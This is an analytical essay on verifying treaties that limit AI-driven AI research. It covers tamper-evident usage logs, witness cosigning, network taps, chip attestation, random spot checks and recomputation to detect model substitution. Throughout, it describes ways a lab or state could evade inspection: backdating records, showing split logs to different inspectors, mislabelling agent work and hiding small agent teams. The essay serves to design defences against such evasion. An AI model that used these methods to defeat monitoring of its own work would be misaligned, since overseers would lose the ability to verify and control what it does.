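A message received on 1 March proves that the records it covers existed by 1 March. This could help enforce a rule that a new model must wait 90 days before doing AI research. If the lab had logged a hash of the model's weights by 1 March, it could prove in June that the model was at least 90 days old, and it could not backdate a newer model.

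However, the lab can freely change recent records until the next message goes out. The IETF requires a log to add each accepted entry within a fixed time limit but lets the operator choose the limit. An inspection agreement would need to set that limit.

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, say that the more often an attacker is likely to take over the logging machine, the more often it should report to a trusted one. But a lab under inspection controls its machines all the time, so the interval between reports should depend on how soon the lab would know which records it needed to fake.

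The interval between commitments should be much shorter than the shortest time limit in the agreement. Under a four-hour limit on unsupervised running time, a lab that commits once a day might notice at 6 p.m. that an agent has been running alone since 9 a.m. Its staff could then insert false human messages timestamped 1 p.m. and 5 p.m., and the day's top value would protect the false records. If the lab commits every ten minutes, staff would have to insert the 1 p.m. message by about 1:10, only minutes after the agent reached its limit. Anyone watching the agent that closely could just as easily have sent a real message on time.

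A cap on monthly tokens is less demanding. With daily commitments, a lab that realizes on the 28th that it will exceed the cap can no longer lower the usage it recorded for the first 27 days. It would have had to under-report that usage before it knew it needed to. Haber and Stornetta call documents "tamper-unpredictable" if nobody has the knowledge or motive to alter them until long after they are created. Many usage records are probably like this, but a lab that planned a secret research program from the start would know which records to falsify.

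Frequent commitments also do little good if the software writes records late. If an agent works for six hours and the software writes a single record at the end, the lab has six hours to decide what to put in it. The software should write one record when the agent starts, one for each human message or launched job, and one at the end.

### Showing different histories to different readers

A lab could keep two logs, sending the top values of log A to inspectors in Beijing and those of log B to an international agency in Geneva. Each log only grows, so all the consistency proofs pass and neither recipient notices anything wrong. The IETF acknowledges that a dishonest log operator could evade its checks this way.

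The inspectors could catch the lab by comparing top values. They can also use witnesses, outside parties that keep copies of the top values and never need to see the records. Under the technical specification *tlog witness*, the log's operator sends each witness the new top value and a consistency proof. The witness checks both against the last value it verified and, if the new tree extends the old one, adds its signature and the time. Each witness needs to store only the latest value. Under a related specification, *tlog cosignature*, readers check that enough witnesses have signed before they trust a membership proof.

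One witness isn't enough. A contributor to the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that develops such logs, pointed out in 2022 that a witness's signature shows only that nobody has presented that witness with a conflicting history. Another message on the list describes the worst case, in which two readers rely on completely separate witnesses and the log's operator can show each reader and that reader's witnesses a different tree without anyone noticing. Readers therefore need witnesses in common.

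An early Sigsum design lets each reader require a minimum number of signatures from a list of witnesses. The right minimum depends on how many witnesses might be corrupt. Suppose there are five witnesses, and one will sign anything. If readers require three signatures, the lab can show log A to two of the honest witnesses and log B to the other two. The corrupt witness signs both, so each log gets three signatures. If readers require four, each log needs signatures from three of the four honest witnesses. No honest witness will sign both, so at most one log can pass.

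But if four of the five witnesses must sign, any two can stop an honest lab's log by refusing. A rival state that controlled two witnesses could block the lab's commitments and then complain that they were missing. The parties would probably want several witnesses from neutral countries and a rule for what happens when some witnesses don't sign.

If the lab signs two conflicting top values, whoever holds both has evidence that anyone can check with the lab's public key. Publishing every top value in a newspaper would also make it hard for the lab to show different values to different readers. Neither signing nor publishing the values would reveal a second log that the lab kept to itself, so a lab could run its research from an accurate private log and show everyone else the same false one.

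### Who holds the keys

A signature is useful as evidence only if nobody but the signer could have made it. If the inspectors held a copy of the lab's signing key, they could sign a conflicting top value themselves and frame the lab. Even if only the lab holds the key, it can respond to embarrassing evidence by claiming that a hacker stole the key. The agreement should therefore require the lab to report a stolen key promptly and switch to a new one. Top values that witnesses signed before the report would still count.

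Schneier and Kelsey deal with a logging machine that starts out honest and later falls to an attacker. The machine and a trusted computer elsewhere share a secret starting key. For each record, the machine does the following:

1. It adds the record to a hash chain.
2. It uses the current key to compute a code that authenticates the new chain value.
3. It hashes the key to make the next one, and erases the old key.

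A hacker who breaks in at noon finds only the key in use at noon and can't use it to work out the morning's keys. The hacker can delete the morning's records but can't forge replacements, and the trusted computer can detect the damage by recalculating every key.

This scheme would protect an honest lab against a hacker or a dishonest employee, but it would not protect inspectors against the lab itself, which could keep a copy of the starting key and rewrite the whole day's record. It would work against the lab only if the keys were inside a device that the lab could not read or reset. Without such a device, inspectors would have to rely on the top values that outsiders already hold.

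Encryption gives a lab another way to destroy records. In Schneier and Kelsey's system, the machine encrypts each record with a separate key, so a reader who receives one key can read that record but can't alter it or read any others. A lab could store its transcripts this way and release keys on request. But destroying a short key would make a transcript as unreadable as destroying the disk. The lab could divide a backup of the keys between itself and a neutral party, so that neither could read the archive alone. The neutral party would have to check that the backup worked, since the lab could deposit random numbers instead.

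### Deleting the data

If the lab erases its log, inspectors are left with valid commitments to data that no longer exist. Losing the salts has a similar effect, because inspectors can no longer check a record against its hash. Schneier and Kelsey note that cryptography can reveal deletion but not prevent it. Preventing it requires a medium that cannot be erased, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout.

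In Haber and Stornetta's system, a time-stamp is worthless if its owner can't produce the document. That works for an inventor who wants credit for an idea, since losing the notebook hurts only the inventor. But a lab under inspection may have good reason to lose its records. If the lab committed to a record and can't produce it during the agreed retention period, that failure should therefore count as a violation in itself. Otherwise, the easiest way to cheat would be to lose the record and blame a disk failure.

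The lab can't reasonably keep everything forever, though. At 8.5 terabytes a day, short records alone take up about 3 petabytes a year, and full transcripts could need far more. Stored transcripts are also an attractive target for spies. The parties might agree to keep short records for ten years and transcripts for two.

Crosby and Wallach's tree can allow such deletions while exposing others. Each record could include the date until which the lab must keep it, and each point in the tree would carry the latest such date among the records below it. Once a branch's date had passed, the lab could delete the branch and keep only its hash and date. Inspectors could verify from the remaining hashes that the lab had deleted nothing too early. Records with similar dates should go in the same branch, because one long-lived record would otherwise keep the lab from deleting the hashes around it.

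Short retention periods help a lab that breaks the rules and keeps it hidden until the records are deleted. If a former employee reveals in 2030 what a lab's agents did in 2027, inspectors can't check the account against transcripts that the lab lawfully deleted in 2029.

### When the cryptography fails

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms from the US standards agency NIST. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027. They named no algorithms, so readers can't tell from the statement whether the weaknesses affect the hashes, signatures or other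 parts of a tamper-evident log.

Any log that must remain reliable for ten years has to allow for such discoveries, whose effects would depend on which part failed. If someone broke the signature algorithm, forgers could sign top values in the lab's name, but an inspector who had saved the genuine values could still check old records against them. A broken hash function would be worse, because a lab that could find two different records with the same hash could log one and later produce the other. Haber and Stornetta point out that this would cast doubt on every earlier time-stamp, whereas money transfers completed before their security failed would remain valid.

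Their solution was to renew the old certificate by stamping it again with a better method before the old method fails. A year later, *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) corrected an error in this solution. Stamping only the certificate isn't enough, because if two records have the same hash under the old method, the old certificate fits both, and so does a new stamp on that certificate. The new stamp has to cover the record and its certificate together.

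For a lab's log, this means rehashing every stored record with the new function, building a new tree that also includes the old signed top values, and having witnesses sign the new top value. The computing is manageable, since a hundred processor cores, each hashing a gigabyte per second, could rehash a year's 3 petabytes in about nine hours. But once the lab has deleted a transcript, even with permission, nobody can renew its commitment.

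The log's design must also allow for new algorithms. The IETF doesn't let a Certificate Transparency log change its algorithms partway through, because supporting several at once would make the software much more complicated. The operator has to freeze the old log and start a new one. An early design from Sigsum likewise allowed no choice of algorithms. Freezing works well enough if the agreement specifies in advance who can order a switch, how quickly the lab must make it and how the new log will include the old one. The algorithms may have to be replaced more than once. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, though no systems in use were affected.

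Renewal has to happen before the hash function is broken, but the inspected party may be the first to know of a break. Anthropic and OpenAI reported their discoveries to the US government, consulted it about what to disclose, and are keeping their methods secret. A Chinese inspector relying on an American lab's log would have to consider that the lab or the US government might already know how to forge it. An American inspector in a Chinese lab would have the same concern. The parties can guard against this by building two trees over the same records from the start, using unrelated hash functions, and committing to both top values. To swap a record, a forger would then need a replacement that matched the original under both functions. This roughly doubles the computation needed for hashing, which is a small burden if the parties distrust each other enough to want inspections.

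### False records

These methods protect a record only after the lab commits to it. Crosby and Wallach assume that whoever submits a record follows the procedure correctly, and acknowledge that a malicious user could insert garbage. Schneier and Kelsey likewise write that a machine under an attacker's control will log whatever the attacker wants. An AI lab runs the agents, writes the records and maintains the log, so it has the same control as that attacker from the first record.

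Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspector's job into checking that the declared uses of AI chips are what the lab claims and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Inspectors can't do either with a commitment alone, but it keeps the lab from changing its declaration once they start comparing the declaration with other evidence, such as hashes made by devices on the lab's network.

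If the 3 March entry was false when the lab wrote it, its 34 hashes and the signatures of five honest witnesses would prove only that the lab has not changed it since.

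## Recording at a point the lab does not control

Someone at the lab could have falsified the 3 March entry from the start by adding just one line of code to the logging program that changed "training research" to "customer service" whenever a certain team started an agent. Hashes and witnesses would not reveal this, so inspectors need a second record of the same work from a source that the lab can't reprogram.

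The table compares the lab's own log with four other sources, starting with those that depend most on the lab.

| Point of capture | What it shows | Whom inspectors must trust | Cost | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own software | Full text, parent instances, stated purpose | The lab | Almost nothing extra | Now |
| The cloud operator's systems | Which customer used how many chips, and when | The cloud company and its government | Little | Now, if the lab rents its chips |
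| Attestation by the chips | Which software and which model ran | The chip's designer and manufacturer, and whoever guards it | Low for chips that have the feature, very high if millions need replacing | Now for some chips, several years for new features |
| Network taps | All data crossing the tapped links | Whoever builds, installs and guards the taps | Target of 1% to 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware | Months, with a serious effort |
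| Power meters | Roughly how hard the chips worked | Whoever installs and guards the meters | About one simple meter per rack or server | Meters exist, but the methods for interpreting them are unfinished |

### Logs from the lab and its cloud operator

The lab's own log is the most detailed record available, because only the lab's software tracks which agent started which other agent and which engineer approved the work. Inspectors will want this log whatever else they install, and the other sources are mainly useful for checking it.

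Many labs rent chips from cloud companies, which keep their own records for billing. Inspectors can compare those records with the lab's log. If the log accounts for 6,000 chips and the cloud bill covers 10,000, the other 4,000 need an explanation. This comparison takes little work because both records already exist. But a bill doesn't show what the chips were used for, and a lab that owns its data centers has no separate operator whose records inspectors could check.

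A cloud company may also help the lab to cheat. Baker and colleagues plan for a case in which a government coordinates its chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and AI labs against a foreign inspector. The bill and the log could then be false in the same way. Baker and colleagues suggest making cloud companies and host governments responsible for reporting violations. These would normally notice a violation before a foreign inspector did, so their silence could be a sign of complicity. A cloud operator's log is therefore decent evidence if a lab cheats alone, but weak evidence if a state is coordinating the cheating.

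### Attestation by the chips

Some AI chips can prove to an outsider what software they are running, which is known as attestation. The chip contains a secret key. It hashes its software and signs the hashes with the key, and the outsider compares them with the hashes of approved software. Attestation is more useful when combined with secure boot, which stops a chip from starting with unapproved system software, and confidential computing, which prevents even the machine's owner from reading or changing a running program.

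With these features, the lab and the inspectors could agree on a logging program, and the chip's signature would show that this exact program had produced a record. The lab could no longer secretly add code to the program. Baker and colleagues describe "workload certificates", which are statements signed by a chip that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input. The chip could also keep a secure count of its certificates, so that the lab couldn't delete one unnoticed.

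An attested program can reliably record only what it can measure, such as token counts, running times and the hash of a model's weights. If an engineer types "customer service" as the purpose of a task, the chip will sign that entry whether or not it is true.

Parts of this already work. Existing chips can prove, for example, that they are genuine Nvidia products with the latest security updates, according to *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025). Aarne proposes extending such proofs to a whole data center and adding tamper-evident cameras and access controls that outsiders can check. Much of the technology exists, but there are no precise standards that a government could require or a treaty could cite. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has also piloted confidential computing with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined,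 running safety tests without exposing either side's data.

The records can be trusted only if a key stays secret inside a machine that the lab owns. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that somebody with physical access to a chip might extract its key, and the lab always has that access. With the key, the lab could sign false records on any computer. Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by their physical differences instead, and in small tests their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy. This would help inspectors confirm which chip they were dealing with, but not what it had been running.

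The security record of these features is poor. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who broke an Intel security module with a laptop in 2020, despite the module's high security certification. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such technology. Engineers typically can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The replacements would also have to come from a designer and a factory that the inspectors trusted, and a Chinese inspector might distrust Nvidia as much as an American one would distrust Huawei.

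### Taps and meters

A network tap copies the traffic on a data link without altering it. Telecom and financial companies already use them. The stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to tap, time-stamp and store traffic on its Frankfurt network, and about 100 American telecom providers have a tap-based product for lawful interception.

The closer a tap is to the chips, the more it captures and the harder it is to build. Baker and colleagues explain that AI chips exchange data with each other and with their memory at terabytes per second, over connections that are often proprietary or built into the same package as the chip. Tapping these connections would mean redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the data center. Connections between servers carry around 100 gigabytes per second, which is easier to handle but would still fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds.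 Cankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a tap on the links between racks can't capture data passing between chips in the same rack.

Encryption is another obstacle. If the lab encrypts its traffic, inspectors can't read what a tap copies unless the lab later supplies the key.

Power meters don't read any of the lab's data, so labs should find them easier to accept. But Baker and colleagues say there is no simple way to work out a chip's rate of computation from its power draw. Different kinds of work use anywhere from under 1% to about 90% of a chip's theoretical capacity, and the relationship between that percentage and power draw is complicated. A meter would at least show that a supposedly idle rack was busy, and its readings can help inspectors compare a site's declared work with its capacity.

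Some researchers would restrict the network instead of copying its traffic. Training a large model requires many chips to exchange large amounts of data, while a finished model can run on a small group of chips. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, by the startup Lucid Computing, proposes dividing a data center into small groups of machines and limiting the traffic between them. Lucid's central estimates are that this would make secret training 1,000 to 10,000 times less efficient. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits separated training from inference. The method is simpler than tapping, and Lucid considers it deployable today. But research agents use inference, so they would run as well under these limits as customer-service agents.

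### A design with no shared chips

The most detailed plan for capturing agents' work is *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Naci Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI. Cankaya plans for the worst case, in which the inspected state and all of its companies are working together to break the agreement, and the inspecting state wants to use its equipment to steal model weights and code. Cankaya presents the plan as a working draft and asks readers to find its mistakes.

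The design divides the data center into pods, groups of up to a few hundred AI chips. Chips in a pod exchange data freely, and nobody taps those connections. The pod communicates with everything else over monitored links that carry prompts, replies, files and the commands that manage the machines. The inspectors' taps sit on these links. The procedure, slightly simplified, is as follows:

1. The tap copies everything that enters or leaves the pod. The lab keeps its own copy.
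2. The tap divides the traffic into groups of packets (the small units in which networks send data) and hashes each group. It has no means of interpreting the contents.
3. The tap sends the hashes out over an optical fiber. A splitter on the fiber gives the lab a copy of the signal, and the lab recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic. If the two sets match, the tap has sent the agreed hashes and no other data.
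4. The lab's equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and back into new light before passing it on. This removes anything that the tap might have hidden in the light itself. The equipment can also send the hashes in batches or at random times, so that their timing reveals nothing.
5. A second splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the inspectors' device, which checks that the lab has passed on every hash unchanged.
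6. Both sides store the hashes and note when they arrived. The tap doesn't add times itself, because it could hide data in the last digits of a time-stamp.

The lab also writes a manifest listing what each stretch of traffic contained. Inspectors might learn from a public version that one range of hashes covers a reply to a prompt and the next covers a file download. A private version, kept inside the building, would contain the tokens and some intermediate results of the model's calculations.

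Inspectors need the manifest because the tap splits traffic without regard to its meaning. A single hash might cover the end of one agent's reply, a piece of a software update and the beginning of someone else's prompt. Without it, inspectors would have to ask for long stretches of traffic and hope they contained something complete. The lab can label traffic falsely, but inspectors can later choose a stretch at random and have the lab enter the original data into a secure evaluation room. Computers there check the data against both the label and the tap's hashes.

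Suppose the lab labels the traffic from the 3 March session as customer service, though the agent was improving a training algorithm. If inspectors choose that stretch, the lab has three options. It can produce the real traffic, which shows the agent editing training code. It can invent a customer-service conversation, but the hashes won't match. Or it can produce nothing, which Cankaya counts as failing the check. The lab's own log didn't prevent this kind of forgery, because the lab could invent the conversation first and then hash it. With a tap, the hashes exist before the lab knows which stretches inspectors will choose.

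The lab can't simply switch off the taps either, because the inspectors would notice that the hashes had stopped. It would have to keep the taps producing believable false hashes.

### Why each side can use its own chips

Neither side has to trust a chip from the other in this procedure, because the inspectors calculate the hashes with their own tap and the lab checks them on its own computer. Ideally, Cankaya would build each tap from several simple devices from different suppliers, all calculating the same hashes, so that one faulty or compromised device would stand out.

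Both sides have to trust the optical parts. The simplest splitter is made of fused glass fibers, and an inspector with a microscope can see whether anyone has tampered with it. If one side is still suspicious, it can pick a splitter at random, take it away and cut it open in a laboratory.

A chip is much harder to inspect. Cankaya describes an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. They added no components and left the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the sabotage. Cankaya also says that researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states would both trust for checking nuclear warheads, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

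*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) develops the tap into a "Secure Gateway Device", which also processes outgoing traffic to remove spare room that could hide a message. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a variant in which all traffic passes through the inspectors' device, which commits to the traffic in encrypted form. Inspectors would pick outputs at random and measure how well a permitted computation could predict them. The part it couldn't predict would set an upper limit on how much secret work might have left the pod.

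### What the taps could confirm in a usage log

Cankaya designed the system for AI agreements in general. Applied to a usage log, it would confirm some fields better than others. Once the lab reveals a stretch of traffic, anyone can count the tokens in it. Reading the text gives a good idea of the agent's purpose, and the arrival times of the hashes show roughly when the work took place. Confirming which model produced the text requires recomputation.

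The taps would be less help in checking human supervision. The traffic might show that an agent received a message at 1 p.m., but a person and a script can send identical messages. The taps also wouldn't show which agent started which, unless the lab's software included that in its requests.

It also matters where the software that manages the agents runs. If it runs on ordinary servers outside the pod, every instruction to the model and every reply crosses a tapped link. If it runs inside, a hundred agents could exchange messages all night and only the final result would cross one. Cankaya's design partly deals with this by requiring that inspectors be able to reproduce nearly all of a pod's output from its input, so the lab would have to account for the agents' work to explain the result. A simpler rule for a treaty on automated research would be to keep the managing software outside the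 pods.

The amount of data looks manageable under invented but illustrative figures. Suppose a pod reads and writes a million tokens per second, at four bytes each, and other traffic makes the total a hundred times larger. The link would carry 400 megabytes per second, and the lab would have to store about 35 terabytes a day for each pod. If the tap produced one 32-byte hash per megabyte, about 1.1 gigabytes of hashes per pod would leave the site each day.

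The factor of a hundred matters because Cankaya's cost estimate assumes the links carry at most about a hundred times the expected traffic of prompts and replies. Cankaya lists the actual mix of traffic as an open question. The size of the packet groups is also undecided, and very small groups would be as easy to guess as unsalted records.

### Guards, wiring and missing parts

All of this assumes that the taps cover every link. One unmonitored cable would let a pod communicate without leaving any hashes, and the inspectors' records would look normal. Cankaya assumes that no such cable exists and leaves secure installation to later work. Data could also leave a pod by physical routes other than its cables, and Cankaya aims to make those routes too slow to be useful rather than to block them completely.

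The design therefore needs guards as well as devices. Somebody has to continuously watch who enters the data center, which machines they touch, whether the taps' cables are still in place and what crosses the outer perimeter. Inspectors also have to examine random samples of the optical parts and check who made each device. Cankaya thinks nobody is likely to find a way soon to fully protect unguarded hardware against a highly capable state.

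Whole-lab inspection could supply some of these people, but the inspectors would have to work at data centers, including those owned by cloud companies, as well as in offices.

The figures for cost and installation time are goals. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept the system only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For a site with $10 billion of hardware, those thresholds are $1 billion and $100 million. Installation should take weeks or months, so the design uses parts already on the market where possible.

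Some parts don't exist yet. Researchers at Rice University used a programmable switch to build a device that removes hidden messages from network traffic, but nobody has built one with fixed circuits that a rival state couldn't reprogram. Cankaya also asks how to supply the taps with power, and how a tap could safely raise an alarm if its processors produced different results. Monitoring training would require either much larger pods or taps on much faster connections. Inspectors also can't use a tap to monitor a data center they don't know about.

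### Six layers, and a dispute about chips

Baker and colleagues don't choose a single point of capture. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance by itself if fully developed:

- security features in the AI chips
- network taps
- analog sensors such as power meters, along with recomputation
- programs that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
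- spying by national intelligence agencies

The first three layers need years of development or at least serious testing. The last three need people who are willing to talk or who lie badly, and could start much sooner. They also protect the technical layers, since replacing a chip or rewiring a pod takes accomplices, who might talk or lie badly. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini.

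The layers that rely on people have a weakness when they are used to verify a limit on automated research. Baker and colleagues note that automation could reduce the number of people involved in developing AI. A lab that broke such a limit would need fewer researchers, so fewer people could report it. The technical layers would therefore matter most when a violation was most serious.

The six layers are also designed to detect large violations. Baker and colleagues limit their study to uses of thousands of AI chips for several months, and they expect taps and sensors to leave a margin of error. The 42 agents that could hide in a lab's monthly totals would probably need far fewer chips. Cankaya's design might detect them because it commits to all the traffic, even from small projects, but only if inspectors happened to ask for the right stretch of traffic.

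Harack, Trager and colleagues at the University of Oxford propose a third plan in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They describe two ways to produce trustworthy commitments. One uses the confidential computing features that some AI chips already have, and the other adds new verification hardware to the data center's network, much like Cankaya's taps. They would send the underlying data in encrypted form to a neutral data center that both sides had built and inspected, whereas Cankaya would keep it inside the lab's own site. They estimate that engineers could design, build and deploy verification devices separate from the AI chips in as little as several months, but that adding new features to the chips would take several years.

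All three plans include network taps or similar devices and need physical inspection, but they disagree about how far rival states can trust a chip. Harack and colleagues are the most willing to trust one. They consider existing confidential computing extremely useful and see potential for a quick rollout, although they want more research on whether it can survive highly sophisticated attacks. For the new network devices, they suggest that the two sides could make simple chips together in older factories. Baker and colleagues think that current security features are unlikely to be robust. They are more hopeful about later generations, if inspectors can compare random samples with the published design by removing each chip's layers one at a time and scanning them. Cankaya wants researchers to give much lower priority to building complex chips that both states would trust.

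Cankaya's argument is the stronger one if an agreement has to start soon. Removing a chip's layers destroys it, so inspectors can never examine the particular chip that produces the records, and a state that had sabotaged only a few chips could hope that none of them would be sampled. Past failures of security features are another reason for doubt. These are reasons not to rely on attestation alone, but a lab whose chips already support it could easily turn it on. A state that wanted to falsify the records would then have to defeat both the chips and the taps and make their false records match. Harack and colleagues recommend a similar combination, because the two methods depend on trusting different things.

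### What engineers have built

Two small companies are testing parts of these plans. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, which appeared after the July 2026 statement by AI lab employees, describes both projects. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot combines network taps with DiFR, a method that reruns a model's work and checks whether the result matches the original, allowing for tiny differences in arithmetic. The firm is also working on packet hashing, power analysis and ways to prove that a machine's memory has been wiped.

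Lucid Computing is running a testbed on racks of Nvidia H100 servers in a research cluster so that attackers can try to defeat the verification methods. A government-funded red team, made up of experts who play the cheating side, controls the test plan and publishes the results even when a method fails. This should produce better evidence than a demonstration by a system's designers, who want it to succeed and may overlook the same weakness in testing that they overlooked in the design. A rival state would probably still want to send its own red team.

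Amodo reports no test results from either project. Even good results from a few racks would not show whether the taps can keep up with a pod of several hundred chips, or whether guards can watch the cables in a data center with hundreds of thousands of chips.

*Fides*, an open-source software testbed for a tap that hashes packets, reports Amodo's own assessment of the remaining engineering. Of the 17 areas of work that the approach needs, Amodo rated four as active, six as not started and seven as not on track. Only 11 of the 17 include any work that programmers could do without new hardware. Harack and colleagues think focused effort could make deployment possible within several months, but that would take far more effort than is being made now.

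## Checking that logged entries are true

Once a lab has committed to its log, inspectors can test whether the entries are true by checking a random few of them, much as a tax office audits some returns and accepts the rest. A spot check would work like this:

1. The lab sends the day's top value.
2. The inspectors draw entry numbers at random.
3. For each number, the lab produces the entry, proves that it was in the tree and supplies the data behind it: the text the model read and wrote, its settings and the hash of its weights.
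4. The inspectors compare these data with the lab's commitment and, if the site has network taps, with the taps' hashes.
5. They check that the named model, given the logged input, produces the logged output.

The entries to check must be drawn after the lab commits to its log, since a lab that knew the draw in advance could log those entries honestly and falsify the rest. The lab also needs protection from inspectors, who might pick whatever research their own country's labs most wanted to see if they could choose freely. To prevent this, each side can commit to a secret number beforehand. Both reveal their numbers once the top value has arrived, and the sum determines the draw. A side that refuses to reveal its number must face consequences, or it could escape any draw it disliked.

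### How many entries to check

Suppose a share p of the entries is false. A randomly chosen entry is true with probability 1 − p, and n independently chosen entries are all true with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of catching at least one false entry is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If one entry in a thousand is bad, a sample of 3,000 misses every bad one with probability 0.999^3000, or about 5%, which gives the earlier figure of 95% for altered records. The size of the log doesn't affect this probability, so a sample of 3,000 works as well on 17 billion entries as on 17 million, provided that the same share is false.

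Inspectors can also use the formula in reverse. If all n sampled entries pass, they can calculate the false share, p, that would have had only a 5% chance of producing that result. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If all entries in a sample of 3,000 pass, inspectors can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of entries in the log are false. This assumes that the check catches every false entry it examines. If it misses half of them, inspectors need twice as many samples to reach the same conclusion.

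Even a tiny share of false entries in a huge log can represent a lot of AI work. A sample of 10,700 entries with no false ones rules out a false share above 0.028%. A lab that handles 17 billion requests a day could still have about 4.8 million false entries a day. That many could come from 4,800 agents making 1,000 requests each. The lab with 1,000 researchers in the earlier example ran an average of only 1,033 agents at once.

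| Hidden agents | False entries per day | Share of 17 billion | Sample for a 95% chance | Days needed at 10,700 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 | 4.8 million | 0.028% | 10,700 | 1 |
| 420 | 420,000 | 0.0025% | 121,000 | 11 |
| 42 | 42,000 | 0.00025% | 1.2 million | 114 |

The last column is more encouraging. Samples add up from day to day, so inspectors would probably draw at least one false entry if a small team worked in secret for four months. But they would probably miss a team that needed only two weeks to find a better training algorithm.

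Searching a smaller set of entries would help far more than drawing a larger sample. Most of the 17 billion requests would probably come from customers. If inspectors could sample only internal use, about a million requests a day in the 1,000-researcher lab, the 42 agents would make 4% of those requests and a sample of 72 would be enough. But a dishonest lab would log hidden internal use as customer traffic, so inspectors can use the small sample only if they have independent evidence of which requests are internal.

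If inspectors draw entries at random, an entry covering a 40-million-token session has the same chance of being checked as one covering a one-line question. They could instead draw a random token from the day's total and check the entry that contains it. An entry that understated its tokens would then be drawn too rarely, so it makes sense to use both methods.

### Why the same model gives different answers

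The obvious way to carry out step 5 is recomputation, which means rerunning the logged work and comparing the results. This is difficult because even a rerun done faithfully often produces different text.

A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software usually adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that produces the same sequence every time, so a rerun with the logged seed uses the same numbers. The scores can still change slightly because chips round after each calculation, which makes the result depend on the order of the additions. With four-digit precision, for example, adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because each sum rounds back to 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001.

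The order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text may then differ. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers ran one prompt 1,000 times on the same model and got 80 different texts, even though they always took the highest-scoring token and used no random numbers.

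Engineers can remove much of this noise by using software that always adds numbers in the same order. Inspectors could then demand an exact match when the chips are identical. But labs use several kinds of chips and change their software often, so inspectors would probably have to tolerate some differences.

### Telling noise from substitution

DiFR, the method Amodo is building into its pilot, measures how large the differences are. The checker feeds the logged text through the model in one pass instead of generating new text. This gives the model's scores at every position, based on the logged tokens before it, so one changed token doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison. Models also process text three to five times faster this way than they generate it.

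At each position, the checker adds the random numbers from the logged seed and calculates

gap = highest total − total of the logged token

If the logged token is the one the checker would have picked, the gap is zero. Suppose the checker's best token has a total of 5.02. A logged token with a total of 5.01 probably won a near tie because of rounding, but rounding would not explain a total of 3.00. The checker averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs.

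Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters in nine setups each, generating about a million tokens per setup. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method almost perfectly detected a model with weights cut to 4 bits each, a common way to save money, within 300 tokens. A subtler change, storing the model's working memory at lower precision, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The method also withstood a simple attack that reduced an older test to near chance, in which the cheater adjusts the randomness of the output to look normal on average.

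The method did worse when honest runs came from a mixture of chips. On the largest model, it couldn't reliably detect a slight increase in randomness or a bug that occasionally picked the wrong one of the two best tokens. One software package was so noisy that Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their honest baseline. When the checker used the same chips and software as the provider, the method detected even the smallest changes. Inspectors would therefore want to copy the lab's setup closely, which may mean relying on chips and code from the country they are inspecting.

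These experiments address a company that secretly saves money on every request, so the checker can pool tokens from many requests. If a lab falsified only one entry in 3,600, pooling the inspectors' whole sample would hide the false entry among thousands of honest ones. Inspectors would do better to pool the requests from a single agent instance, since an agent that makes 1,000 requests and writes 500 tokens each time leaves 500,000 tokens to test.

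Testing many entries would also produce many false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated their method at false-alarm rates of up to 1%. At 1%, a daily sample of 10,700 honest entries would produce 107 false alarms, so inspectors would need to test more of an agent's text before accusing anyone.

The lab's likely motive also differs from that of a cheating company, which runs a worse model than it advertises. A lab under a treaty might run a better model than it logs. A new model trained from scratch should be easy to tell from an old one, but a model with only a few days of extra training might be much harder to tell apart. The published tests of DiFR cover compression, wrong settings and bugs, but not this case.

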